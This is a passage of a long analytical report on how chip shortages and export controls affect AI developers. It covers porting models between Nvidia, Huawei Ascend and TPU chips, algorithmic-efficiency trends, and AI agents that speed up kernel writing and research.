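Several executives have said that the restrictions held Chinese developers back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The executives may have reason to exaggerate, since blaming Washington is easier than admitting a mistake. But a company's share price usually falls when it tells investors to expect less growth, so Wu's statement is fairly strong evidence.

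Zhipu has reportedly fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot forecasts that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Reuters linked both to the November rule. But its report on Zhipu came out only about a week after the rule took effect, and existing data centres had 90 days to comply. Some of Zhipu's delay probably started earlier, because of the general chip shortage or ordinary training problems.

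The controls more clearly contributed to the gap in computing capacity. China had about 14% of the world's AI computing capacity by ChinaTalk's estimate, and its companies would surely have bought more without the controls. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have large profits from other businesses, and they were willing to pay to rent computing capacity abroad and to buy chips designed to be worse than the ones available to Americans.

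Chinese developers produced excellent models with the chips they had, and the H800's slow links between chips shaped the design of DeepSeek-V3. Export controls also gave Huawei, Cambricon and T-Head customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. By April 2026, Chinese-designed chips made up about a third of the country's computing capacity.

Export controls can both reduce a developer's computing capacity and push it to find more efficient methods. Effective compute is physical computing capacity multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the controls halved a developer's computing capacity and led it to methods 1.5 times as efficient as those it would otherwise have used. The developer would look unusually efficient to outsiders, but it would have only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the effective compute it would have had without the controls. Its methods would have to be twice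 as efficient to make up for the lost capacity.

Nobody can measure either number, because there is no DeepSeek with unrestricted access to chips to compare against. Scarcity does not explain all of DeepSeek's main ideas. Google researchers had published mixture-of-experts models years before the first ban, and every developer gains from cheaper training. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can apply them to far larger fleets of chips. Efficiency gains that the controls prompted in China may therefore have done little to close the gap.

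V3 is also a poor test of strict controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that were legal to buy until October 2023. A ban takes years to constrain developers when the chips they already own last for years, and smuggling and rentals weakened the controls further. The November 2026 rule closes more of these routes at once than any earlier rule, so it may have a larger effect than the previous four years suggest.

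Beijing's own policy also contributed to the growth of domestic chips. China turned away H200s that the United States was willing to sell, and its officials reportedly urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei hardware. China's government therefore chose to accept some of the slowdown from using weaker chips in order to depend less on American suppliers.

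## What it takes to move a model from one chip to another

Any accelerator can store a trained model, but the software that runs the model quickly is written for one chip family. Chinese developers that switch from Nvidia to Huawei have to rewrite and test that software, as would an American developer that lost a shipment of GPUs and rented TPUs instead. This work can take from a few weeks to more than a year.

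### The layers between a model and a chip

Engineers describe a model in ordinary code, usually Python, as a series of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. They take these operations from a framework, most often PyTorch or Google's JAX. Little of this code refers to the chip. The framework passes each operation to the chip family's software stack, which contains a compiler, a library of ready-made operations and a library for communication between chips.

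| Chip family | Software stack | Common languages for hand-written kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | CUDA | CUDA C++, Triton |
| AMD Instinct | ROCm | HIP, Triton |
| Google TPU | XLA | Pallas |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | NKI |
| Huawei Ascend | CANN | Ascend C, TileLang |

The compiler translates a model's operations into the chip's instructions. It also merges some operations so that intermediate results don't travel to memory and back. Some compilers do this much better than others. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. PyTorch's usual compiler didn't work there, so any operation that Huawei's tools didn't cover ran separately and slowly.

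Engineers hand-write kernels, small programs that run on the chip, for the operations that take the most time. Without them, V4's design would break down into hundreds of small operations, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One of DeepSeek's kernels overlaps the experts' calculations with the traffic between chips, which made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips but at first published only the CUDA version. Anyone moving V4 to a third family of chips would have had to write an equivalent or accept a slower model.

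Number formats also make a model harder to move. V4-Flash stores most of its parameters in four bits each, and AMD's older MI250 can't calculate with four-bit numbers, so it has to unpack them first. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) lists this unpacking among the main overheads of running the model there. Different chips also add numbers in different orders, and because each step rounds the result, the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware. Ríos and colleagues cite research that found accuracy varying by up to 9%, partly because of the hardware.

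A chip's memory determines how many chips are needed to hold a model. Yu's larger model took up about 540 gigabytes. Two of Nvidia's B300s could barely hold it, but Yu had to spread it over all 16 Ascends, which have 64 gigabytes each. The software could split a layer across no more than eight chips, so Yu had to put the first half of the layers on one group of eight and the second half on the other. Nobody had tested that arrangement with this kind of model, and at first it corrupted the output without any error message.

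When a model is split across chips, the chips have to send data to each other. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's expert layers do 6,144 operations for every byte they send. A chip as fast as the H100 would therefore need a connection of about 320 gigabytes a second to avoid waiting for data. With half that bandwidth, it would be idle half the time in those layers, even though its H100e rating would be the same.

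### Inference moves more easily than training

A developer can move inference one model at a time. It can put a copy of the model on the new chips, send them 1% of requests, compare the answers with those from the old chips, and gradually send more. If something goes wrong, it can send the requests back to the old chips.

Moving a model to another chip can take a few weeks if the new chip's software stack is fairly mature. When DeepSeek released V4, AMD's ROCm ran it poorly for the first few days but much better within a month, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's inference software also ran V4 badly at first, and SemiAnalysis had to repair part of that software.

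Yu's move to Ascend was harder. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code and switch off several speed optimizations that gave wrong results or caused crashes. One service worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Another program had to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a crash. Both models eventually worked correctly, and the larger one matched or beat its reference scores on two tests of image understanding. Yu used a single machine and one line of inference software, and later versions may have fixed many of these problems.

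Training is harder to move than inference. A large run keeps thousands of chips synchronised for weeks or months. The chips store the optimiser's records of recent changes as well as the model's parameters, which takes far more memory than storing the parameters alone. Training also needs extra kernels to calculate how each parameter should change.

To move a training run to new chips midway, engineers have to convert all of this to a new layout and reproduce the old chips' arithmetic closely enough for learning to continue normally. If the training error jumps a week later, they have to work out whether the data, the model or the new chips caused it. DeepSeek designed V4's kernels to give exactly the same result every time, partly to make such faults easier to trace. Results that match exactly would be very difficult to maintain across two chip families.

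In a shortage, a developer would therefore do better to finish a training run on its existing chips and move inference to the new ones. It could also change chips between training stages, for example by pre-training (the long first stage, on general text) on one chip family and post-training (the shorter stages that refine the model's behaviour) on another.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Running a model on several chip families takes continuing work because every software update has to run correctly on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

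The first fault was in request routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

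The second problem began on 25 August with a faulty setting on Anthropic's TPU servers. Claude occasionally gave a high probability to a word that made no sense, so an English answer might contain some Thai, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug came from the TPU's compiler, XLA. To write the next word, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate and picks from the most likely ones. On TPUs, many chips share this work, and their rankings have to match. Claude calculated the probabilities in 16 bits, but XLA converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. The different rounding meant that the chips' rankings sometimes differed on which word was most likely, and that word was dropped from the candidates.

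Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Whether the method failed depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected it in Opus 3, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. Anthropic then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

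Anthropic does not say what share of requests either TPU fault affected. The company took weeks to separate the three faults because each caused different symptoms on different platforms, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Its tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

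Only the second and third faults were related to the type of chip. But both occurred on TPUs, which Anthropic already knew well. A developer that adopted an unfamiliar chip in an emergency would probably have more faults of this kind and less time to find them.

### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

After the success of its R1 model in January 2025, DeepSeek tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, its first known attempt to train a major model on them. It never completed a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarised a Financial Times report. The problems included unstable chips, slow connections between them and weak software.

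DeepSeek then began designing its models with Chinese chips in mind. V3.1, released in August 2025, used a number format intended for upcoming Chinese accelerators, as Goldman reported in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (2025). Before releasing V4 in April 2026, DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to tune its software for the model but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same chance, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*.

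How much of V4's training ran on Ascend is unknown. Quartz reported that Huawei acknowledged its chips played a role, while a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Both could be true, since training has several stages.

The best public evidence on training comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on post-training V4-Pro with Ascend 910Cs. The published open-source setup put only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity to useful work. Better division of the model, better scheduling and new kernels raised this to 34.22%. Without these changes, training at the same speed would have taken almost three times as many chips. Profiling showed that communication took 52.2% of the chips' working time. The kernels for V4's unusual attention method were also slow because they spent most of their time moving data, leaving the arithmetic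 units idle.

Post-training DeepSeek's V4 on Huawei chips was a much smaller job than pre-training it, which DeepSeek had done on more than 32 trillion tokens. The post-training apparently used the cluster of about 1,000 chips, equivalent to some 770 H100s, that James described in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with training when Feng (2026) covered the work in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*.

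Ascend's software has improved quickly since then. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main kernel libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, now call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. In December, DeepSeek published its code for serving V4.1 Flash, and the code supports both Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950s already handle a substantial part of DeepSeek's traffic. Over two hours, responses from these chips typically began in 0.28 seconds and then ran at about 138 tokens a second for each user, helped by the fact that most of the input was already cached.

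DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend, according to supply-chain sources quoted in Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls the planned run a crucial test. If the run succeeds, DeepSeek will have needed about two years to go from a failed run to a successful one, with the chip designer's help and strong government encouragement. Zhipu has already disclosed training on Ascend, so the chips can train models, but it is unproven whether they can efficiently train one of V5's size.

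### AI agents that write kernels

Writing kernels by hand used to be one of the slowest parts of moving a model to another chip, but AI agents now write many of them. An agent drafts a kernel, runs it on the chip, checks its output against a trusted version, measures its speed and tries again.

Meta uses this method in production. Its system, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025), produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip in its tests. On production workloads, the kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the code they replaced, and development time fell from weeks to hours. The system also works on Meta's own accelerator, which was not in the underlying models' training data. This matters for switching because developers are most likely to need help with chips that few people know.

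Agents have since matched or beaten human engineers on some important kernels. *MaxKernel* (2026) tested agents on eight production TPU kernels that people had already optimised. The agents' versions averaged 2.32 times the speed of the reference code, compared with 2.02 for the human ones. *KForge* (2026) covers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips, and its kernels ran a small OpenAI model faster on Nvidia's B200 than Nvidia's own inference software did. For Trainium, *NKI-Agent* (2026) trains an agent on 6,000 practice tasks and gives it tools to compile and check its kernels. Huawei's *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) can translate existing kernels between GPUs and Ascend. Its average speedup of 1.46 times is less impressive because it was measured against PyTorch running operations one by one.

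Given these results, agents should shorten a move considerably, but not from months to hours. Suppose a port takes 16 weeks, half of it spent writing kernels and half on testing and tuning the whole system. If agents finish the kernels in a few days, the port still takes more than eight weeks. Agents can also speed up the testing, but they need some of the new chips to test on, and many faults appear only when correct parts run together. Tests of individual kernels could easily miss Anthropic's compiler bug, which came and went depending on unrelated operations, or Yu's worst problems, which came from combining features that may each have worked alone.

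Switching should still be much faster in 2027 than in 2025, especially for inference. The speedup should help the less popular chip families most, since Nvidia already has thousands of engineers writing CUDA kernels.

### Who can already use another family's chips

Being able to switch raises r, the share of a loss that a developer can replace in the exposure formula, but only if the other family has chips to spare. A simple way to combine the two is:

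**r = the smaller of p and (k × u)**

Here p is the share of the lost work that the developer's software can run on the other family, k is the spare capacity there as a share of the loss, and u is how efficiently the moved work uses that capacity compared with the old chips. Suppose a developer loses 500,000 H100e, can move 60% of the work and finds 200,000 H100e of another family to rent, so p is 0.6 and k is 0.4. If the first port runs at a third of the old efficiency, r is 0.13. After tuning raises u to 0.9, r reaches 0.36. Better software can then add very little, because the developer is already using all the chips it could rent.

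Huawei had adapted its whole line of large Ascend systems to run DeepSeek's V4 model, but DeepSeek warned that it could serve only limited traffic until more Ascend 950s arrived in the second half of 2026, the South China Morning Post reported.

Public records make p hard to estimate. In their May 2026 audit of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Ríos and colleagues searched each model's description, paper and code, and found signs of Nvidia in 1,581 of 3,876 models. Over 40% of the models gave no usable clue, so Nvidia appeared in at least two thirds of the rest. The method probably overstates Nvidia's share somewhat, because it treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence, and a developer may include CUDA code just so that others can run the model. Among developers of closed models, OpenAI and Anthropic have each been publicly linked to Nvidia, TPU and Trainium chips, but neither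 says which chips it used to train each model.

Evidence about inference is better, and it gives a rough picture of who already runs production work on more than one type of chip:

| Developer | Chips in production use | What runs outside the main family |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia | Claude runs on all three |
| OpenAI | mainly Nvidia; also Cerebras and, since late 2026, some AMD | inference on Cerebras; AMD use undisclosed |
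| Google DeepMind | mainly TPU | unclear; Google also owns and rents Nvidia chips |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD, its own MTIA | mainly recommendation models on MTIA |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | nothing known |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia, Ascend | much of its inference |
| Alibaba | Nvidia, its own T-Head chips | reportedly some training |

Anthropic is the furthest ahead at moving models between chip families, which let it start using SpaceX's Nvidia chips quickly in 2026. SpaceXAI has the least experience with families other than Nvidia's. That matters less when only TPUs or Trainium are scarce, because Nvidia chips make up most of the rental market. But in a shortage of Nvidia chips, SpaceXAI would have to learn to use another family while Anthropic and others were already bidding for chips of that family.

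## Whether more efficient algorithms reduce dependence on chips

When every chip family is in short supply, a developer can still try to get more out of the chips it has by finding methods that need less computation to train an equally good model or answer the same question. Effective compute is physical capacity multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer's fleet doubles in a year and its methods come to need a third of the computation for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

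By this measure, tripling efficiency has the same effect as tripling the fleet. Efficiency gains would therefore protect developers very well against a supply shock if they continued without new chips. But developers use a large part of their chips to look for better methods, so a shortage could slow efficiency gains as well as fleet growth.

### How fast efficiency has improved

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of language models. They found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.83-fold efficiency gain each year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates nearly the same pace for image recognition, with better algorithms doubling effective compute roughly every nine months.

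The 22,000 figure may be too high, because the models with the best methods also tended to use the most computation, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of ten.

Estimates for recent models are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A disputed LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much larger yearly reduction, 60-fold, in the computation needed to match a capability that other models have already reached.

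Prices have fallen faster than most of these estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

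### Why price falls faster than computation

The price of using AI models can fall even when the models need just as many chips. Chip rental rates may drop, or a company may accept less profit because a competitor has caught up. A fleet of chips can do more work only if a model reaches the same benchmark score with less computation.

Cheaper hardware explains little of the 13-fold fall, since computing per dollar improves by only about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI. Competition may explain more. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until others match it.

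In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these other causes. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running the model. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Some of that gain could still come from hosts that accept losses to win customers.

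| What changes | Yearly factor | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | Ho and colleagues |
| Training computation for a given capability, recent models | about 6 | Epoch AI |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 13 | Roodman and Bye |
| The same price, without hardware and competition | about 3 | *The Price of Progress* |

The distinction between cost and chip use matters most in a shortage, when chip rents rise. After GPU rents rose 30% in early 2026, a model that needed 20% less computation than its predecessor would have cost about 4% more to run, even though it used fewer chips. A price war could also make AI cheaper without reducing the number of chips it needs.

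Both price estimates also describe levels of performance that some model had already reached. GPT-5.6 Luna answers science questions cheaply because OpenAI first spent computing capacity training it. A developer trying to reach a new level can't assume that its costs will fall by close to 13-fold a year. A threefold yearly gain is a more cautious assumption for estimating how long a shortage would delay it.

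### Turning a shortage into a delay

A shortfall of 37.5% sounds severe, but a developer whose fleet quadruples every year could close it fairly quickly. Suppose a shock leaves the developer with 1 − X of the effective compute it had planned, and growth then resumes at a factor of g a year. The developer reaches the level it should already have had after D years, when (1 − X) × g^D = 1. Solving for D gives:

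**D = ln(1/(1 − X)) / ln(g)**

This inverts the earlier formula for late deliveries and replaces chips with effective compute. The developer that planned to grow from 1 million to 4 million H100e reached only 2.5 million, so X is 37.5%. If chips grow fourfold a year and efficiency stays the same, D is 0.47 / 1.39 years, or about four months. If efficiency also triples each year, g is 12 and the delay is a little over two months. Planned compute keeps rising during the delay, so the developer stays that far behind schedule unless it grows faster than it had intended.

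The two-month figure assumes that the shortage doesn't slow research. If it does, the developer falls short on efficiency as well as chips, and the two losses multiply:

| Efficiency in the year of the shock | Shortfall in effective compute | g afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain planned or made | 37.5% | 4 | 4.1 months |
| Triples, as planned | 37.5% | 12 | 2.3 months |
| Doubles instead of tripling | 58% | 12 | 4.2 months |

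So if the shock cuts that year's efficiency gain from threefold to twofold, the delay is as long as it would be without algorithmic progress.

Even if its algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the affected developer would gain little against rivals, because a competitor that received all its chips would be improving its methods too. The affected developer would still have 37.5% less effective compute than if it had kept up. Greater efficiency helps a developer reach a fixed goal sooner, such as a model that can do a particular job, but it restores the developer's competitive position only if the developer finds methods its competitors lack.

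### Do the gains depend on having more chips?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied where the historical efficiency gains came from. They took a small modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the main design before transformers, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

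That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they repeated the comparison by training LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

They then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, where switching from LSTMs to transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training smaller models on more text, known as Chinchilla scaling, saved another factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements brought the total to 3,360, though the first two changes account for 88% of it, counted in doublings. At the much smaller budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the whole decade's progress might have saved only about a factor of 20.

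These results mean that part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from using more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. The models after the first add no new ideas, so the apparent gains come entirely from scaling up.

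A developer hit by a shortage in 2027 would keep the benefits of the transformer. But if the next important method also works best at large scale, the developer would gain less from it and might not notice it, because it would look unremarkable in small experiments. The components whose benefits didn't depend on scale raised compute efficiency less than tenfold in total over 11 years, or under 25% a year. If these were the only kind of gains during the shock in the example above, the developer would end the year with 74% less effective compute than planned, a delay of about six and a half months.

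That is close to a worst case, because the fleet in the example still grows 2.5-fold. The extrapolation is also long, since models in 2023 were thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. The work stops in 2023, before developers made large gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training computation. But reasoning models need much more computation to answer each question, so they save chips in training and use more afterwards.

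In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful about progress with few chips. They divided methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until a model is large. In experiments with small language models of two sizes, combining the compute-independent methods was equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much computation. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones.

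They also estimated the value of individual methods from published results. In the original transformer paper, the best earlier system for translating English into German had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a 23-fold reduction. For English into French, a larger transformer reduced operations about 50-fold. Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as compute-dependent, so they agree with Gundlach and colleagues about the largest gain of the period.

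Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage of mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two, while Sanderson and colleagues put it at about seven and expect the greatest benefits in runs of more than 10²³ operations. Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that export controls can't stop progress. V3 needed about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but its training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is in the range where they expect the greatest benefits. If Sanderson and colleagues are right about mixture-of-experts, V3 shows what a skilled developer can do with a moderately large fleet, but is weak evidence about what one could do with a much smaller fleet.

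The number of chips available at one time can also matter more than the total amount of computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates the two, because some methods take few operations to develop but need a lot of hardware at once. For example, an engineer who wants to speed up the traffic between thousands of chips has to test the change on thousands of chips, even if the test takes only minutes. A developer short of chips could run such a test only by interrupting other work.

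### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

A developer with fewer chips could plan its experiments more carefully, or hire more people to do so. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research computing and research labour. If developers use 2% more computing per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, the elasticity is 2. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, because developers can readily use one in place of the other, and complements if it is below 1. At zero, more of either input is useless without more of the other.

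Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company's staff numbers, wages, computing capacity and chip rents in one year. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58 and their second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

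The answers differ because the two models measure computing in different units. The first uses raw computation. Over the decade, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computation and researchers were substitutes.

The second model counts experiments near the size of a company's largest training runs, on the assumption that small experiments can't show whether a method works at the frontier. Computation became cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. If people could replace experiments, the companies should have shifted their spending towards people. They spent a growing share on computing instead, so the second model treats people and computing as complements.

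The effect of losing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. Suppose a developer spends equally on the two, then loses 37.5% of its research computing. If the elasticity is 2.58, its research effort falls by about 20%, and 44% more labour would make up the loss. If the elasticity is zero, its research effort falls by the full 37.5%, and no amount of hiring would help.

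Neither estimate is reliable enough to choose between these outcomes. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This is a particular problem for their second model, which measures how many large experiments a company can run by dividing its research computing by the size of its training runs. The assumption fixes that ratio at one third for every company and every year. The first model has better data but leaves out the growth of training runs, which clearly affects how much computing researchers need. The true elasticity may well lie between the two estimates, and it probably differs between kinds of research, since testing a new design for the largest models takes many more chips than improving a kernel.

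### AI models as researchers

Hiring 44% more good researchers in a few months would be nearly impossible, but AI models can now supply some of the labour. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In each of eight research tasks, the model proposed an experiment, a separate programming agent ran it on a single H100, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The budget was 40 hours of GPU time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard.

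The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, typically matched the best expert's final score with less than half the GPU time. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A developer that lost 37.5% of its experimental computing would need to use the rest 1.6 times as efficiently to make up for the loss. At the recent pace, models would improve by that much in about two months. This is the best evidence so far that a developer could keep improving its methods through a chip shortage.

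Efficiency gains are harder to achieve in real research at a frontier developer than on these tasks, which had clear scores and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect. Each task also ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so the result measures how much sooner work finishes on the same hardware, not whether a developer could run many experiments at once on fewer chips. The models' final scores, as opposed to the speed at which they reached the experts' level, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

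The models also mostly combined or adjusted known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a wholly new component. They found none among the human experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have required one.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They asked models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If the largest efficiency gains come from rare new designs, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the ability to invent methods matters more than skill at tuning. However, the test covered only one method,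 and AI has been improving so quickly that the result may not hold for long.

AI systems that do research also need accelerators. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with experimental computing, though the gain was within the margin of error, and the total cost rose by 53%. The extra thinking shifts some demand from experiments to inference, which could help a developer whose spare chips are good only for inference but would do little for one short of chips for both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, inference and training as separate potential bottlenecks on research. Some forecasts leave out one or more of these. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, doesn't model limits on experimental computing, so its results can't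 settle whether a chip shortage would slow research.

### Why efficient developers still buy more chips

Developers have bought far more chips as their methods have improved, which suggests that efficiency has not reduced their need for chips. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

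The rebound effect is one possible explanation. When efficiency triples, each request takes a third as many chips to serve, and the developer can lower its price. If customers respond by doubling their usage, the developer needs a third fewer chips than before, but if they increase it sixfold, the developer needs twice as many. Economists have known about this effect since the nineteenth century, when demand for coal rose as steam engines became more efficient.

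*The Price of Progress* contains some indirect evidence of a rebound. Although a given benchmark score became much cheaper to reach, the cost of running the benchmarks on new models stayed level or rose. Developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer. This suggests that developers would rather use efficiency gains to build better models than to buy fewer chips. It doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra demand, since investors were also investing heavily in AI and the models were becoming useful for more kinds of work.

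Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More developers gain access to a given capability, because it takes fewer chips, and developers at the frontier get better performance from the chips they already have. Suppose one developer has 1 million H100e, another has 100,000, and both become ten times as efficient. The smaller one can now do what only the larger one could do before. The larger one can also do more than before, and still has ten times as much effective compute as the smaller one.

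More efficient algorithms reduce dependence on chips most for developers that are not trying to build the best models. A company that wants to match last year's best model at a low price needs fewer chips every year. For OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenue depends on having one of the best models, each gain in efficiency also raises the standard they have to meet. If the gains grow with scale, developers with many chips benefit more from the same published method, and chips become more valuable to them.

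The rebound mostly affects future orders. During a shortage, a developer can keep its prices steady and limit use, so any efficiency gain frees chips immediately. But if the developer already counted on expected gains when it decided how many chips to order, those gains can't also serve as its reserve.

### What a developer can change within days

A developer that serves the public can reduce its need for computation without waiting for a better training method. The policy researcher Lennart Heim described several ways to do this in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* ChatGPT's automatic mode sends simple questions to a model that answers immediately, and uses lengthy reasoning only for hard ones. Anthropic made Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model, the default. It also lowered the default amount of thinking in Claude Code before tightening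 its usage limits in March 2026.

Routing can save a lot of computation. If 60% of the computation goes on questions that a smaller model could answer with a tenth of the computation, sending them to that model cuts the total by 54%. Some quality is lost when the system misjudges a question.

Caching reduces computation without making a model's output worse. A model can store its calculations for text it has already read, such as a long document or a set of instructions, and reuse them for the next message. In early trials of their research agents, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to use caching better, which cut the cost of running the models about fivefold without affecting results. Those agents reread the same material many times, and a service that mostly answers short, unrelated questions would save much less. Most large developers also already use caching.

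| Measure | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | hours to days | frustrated customers |
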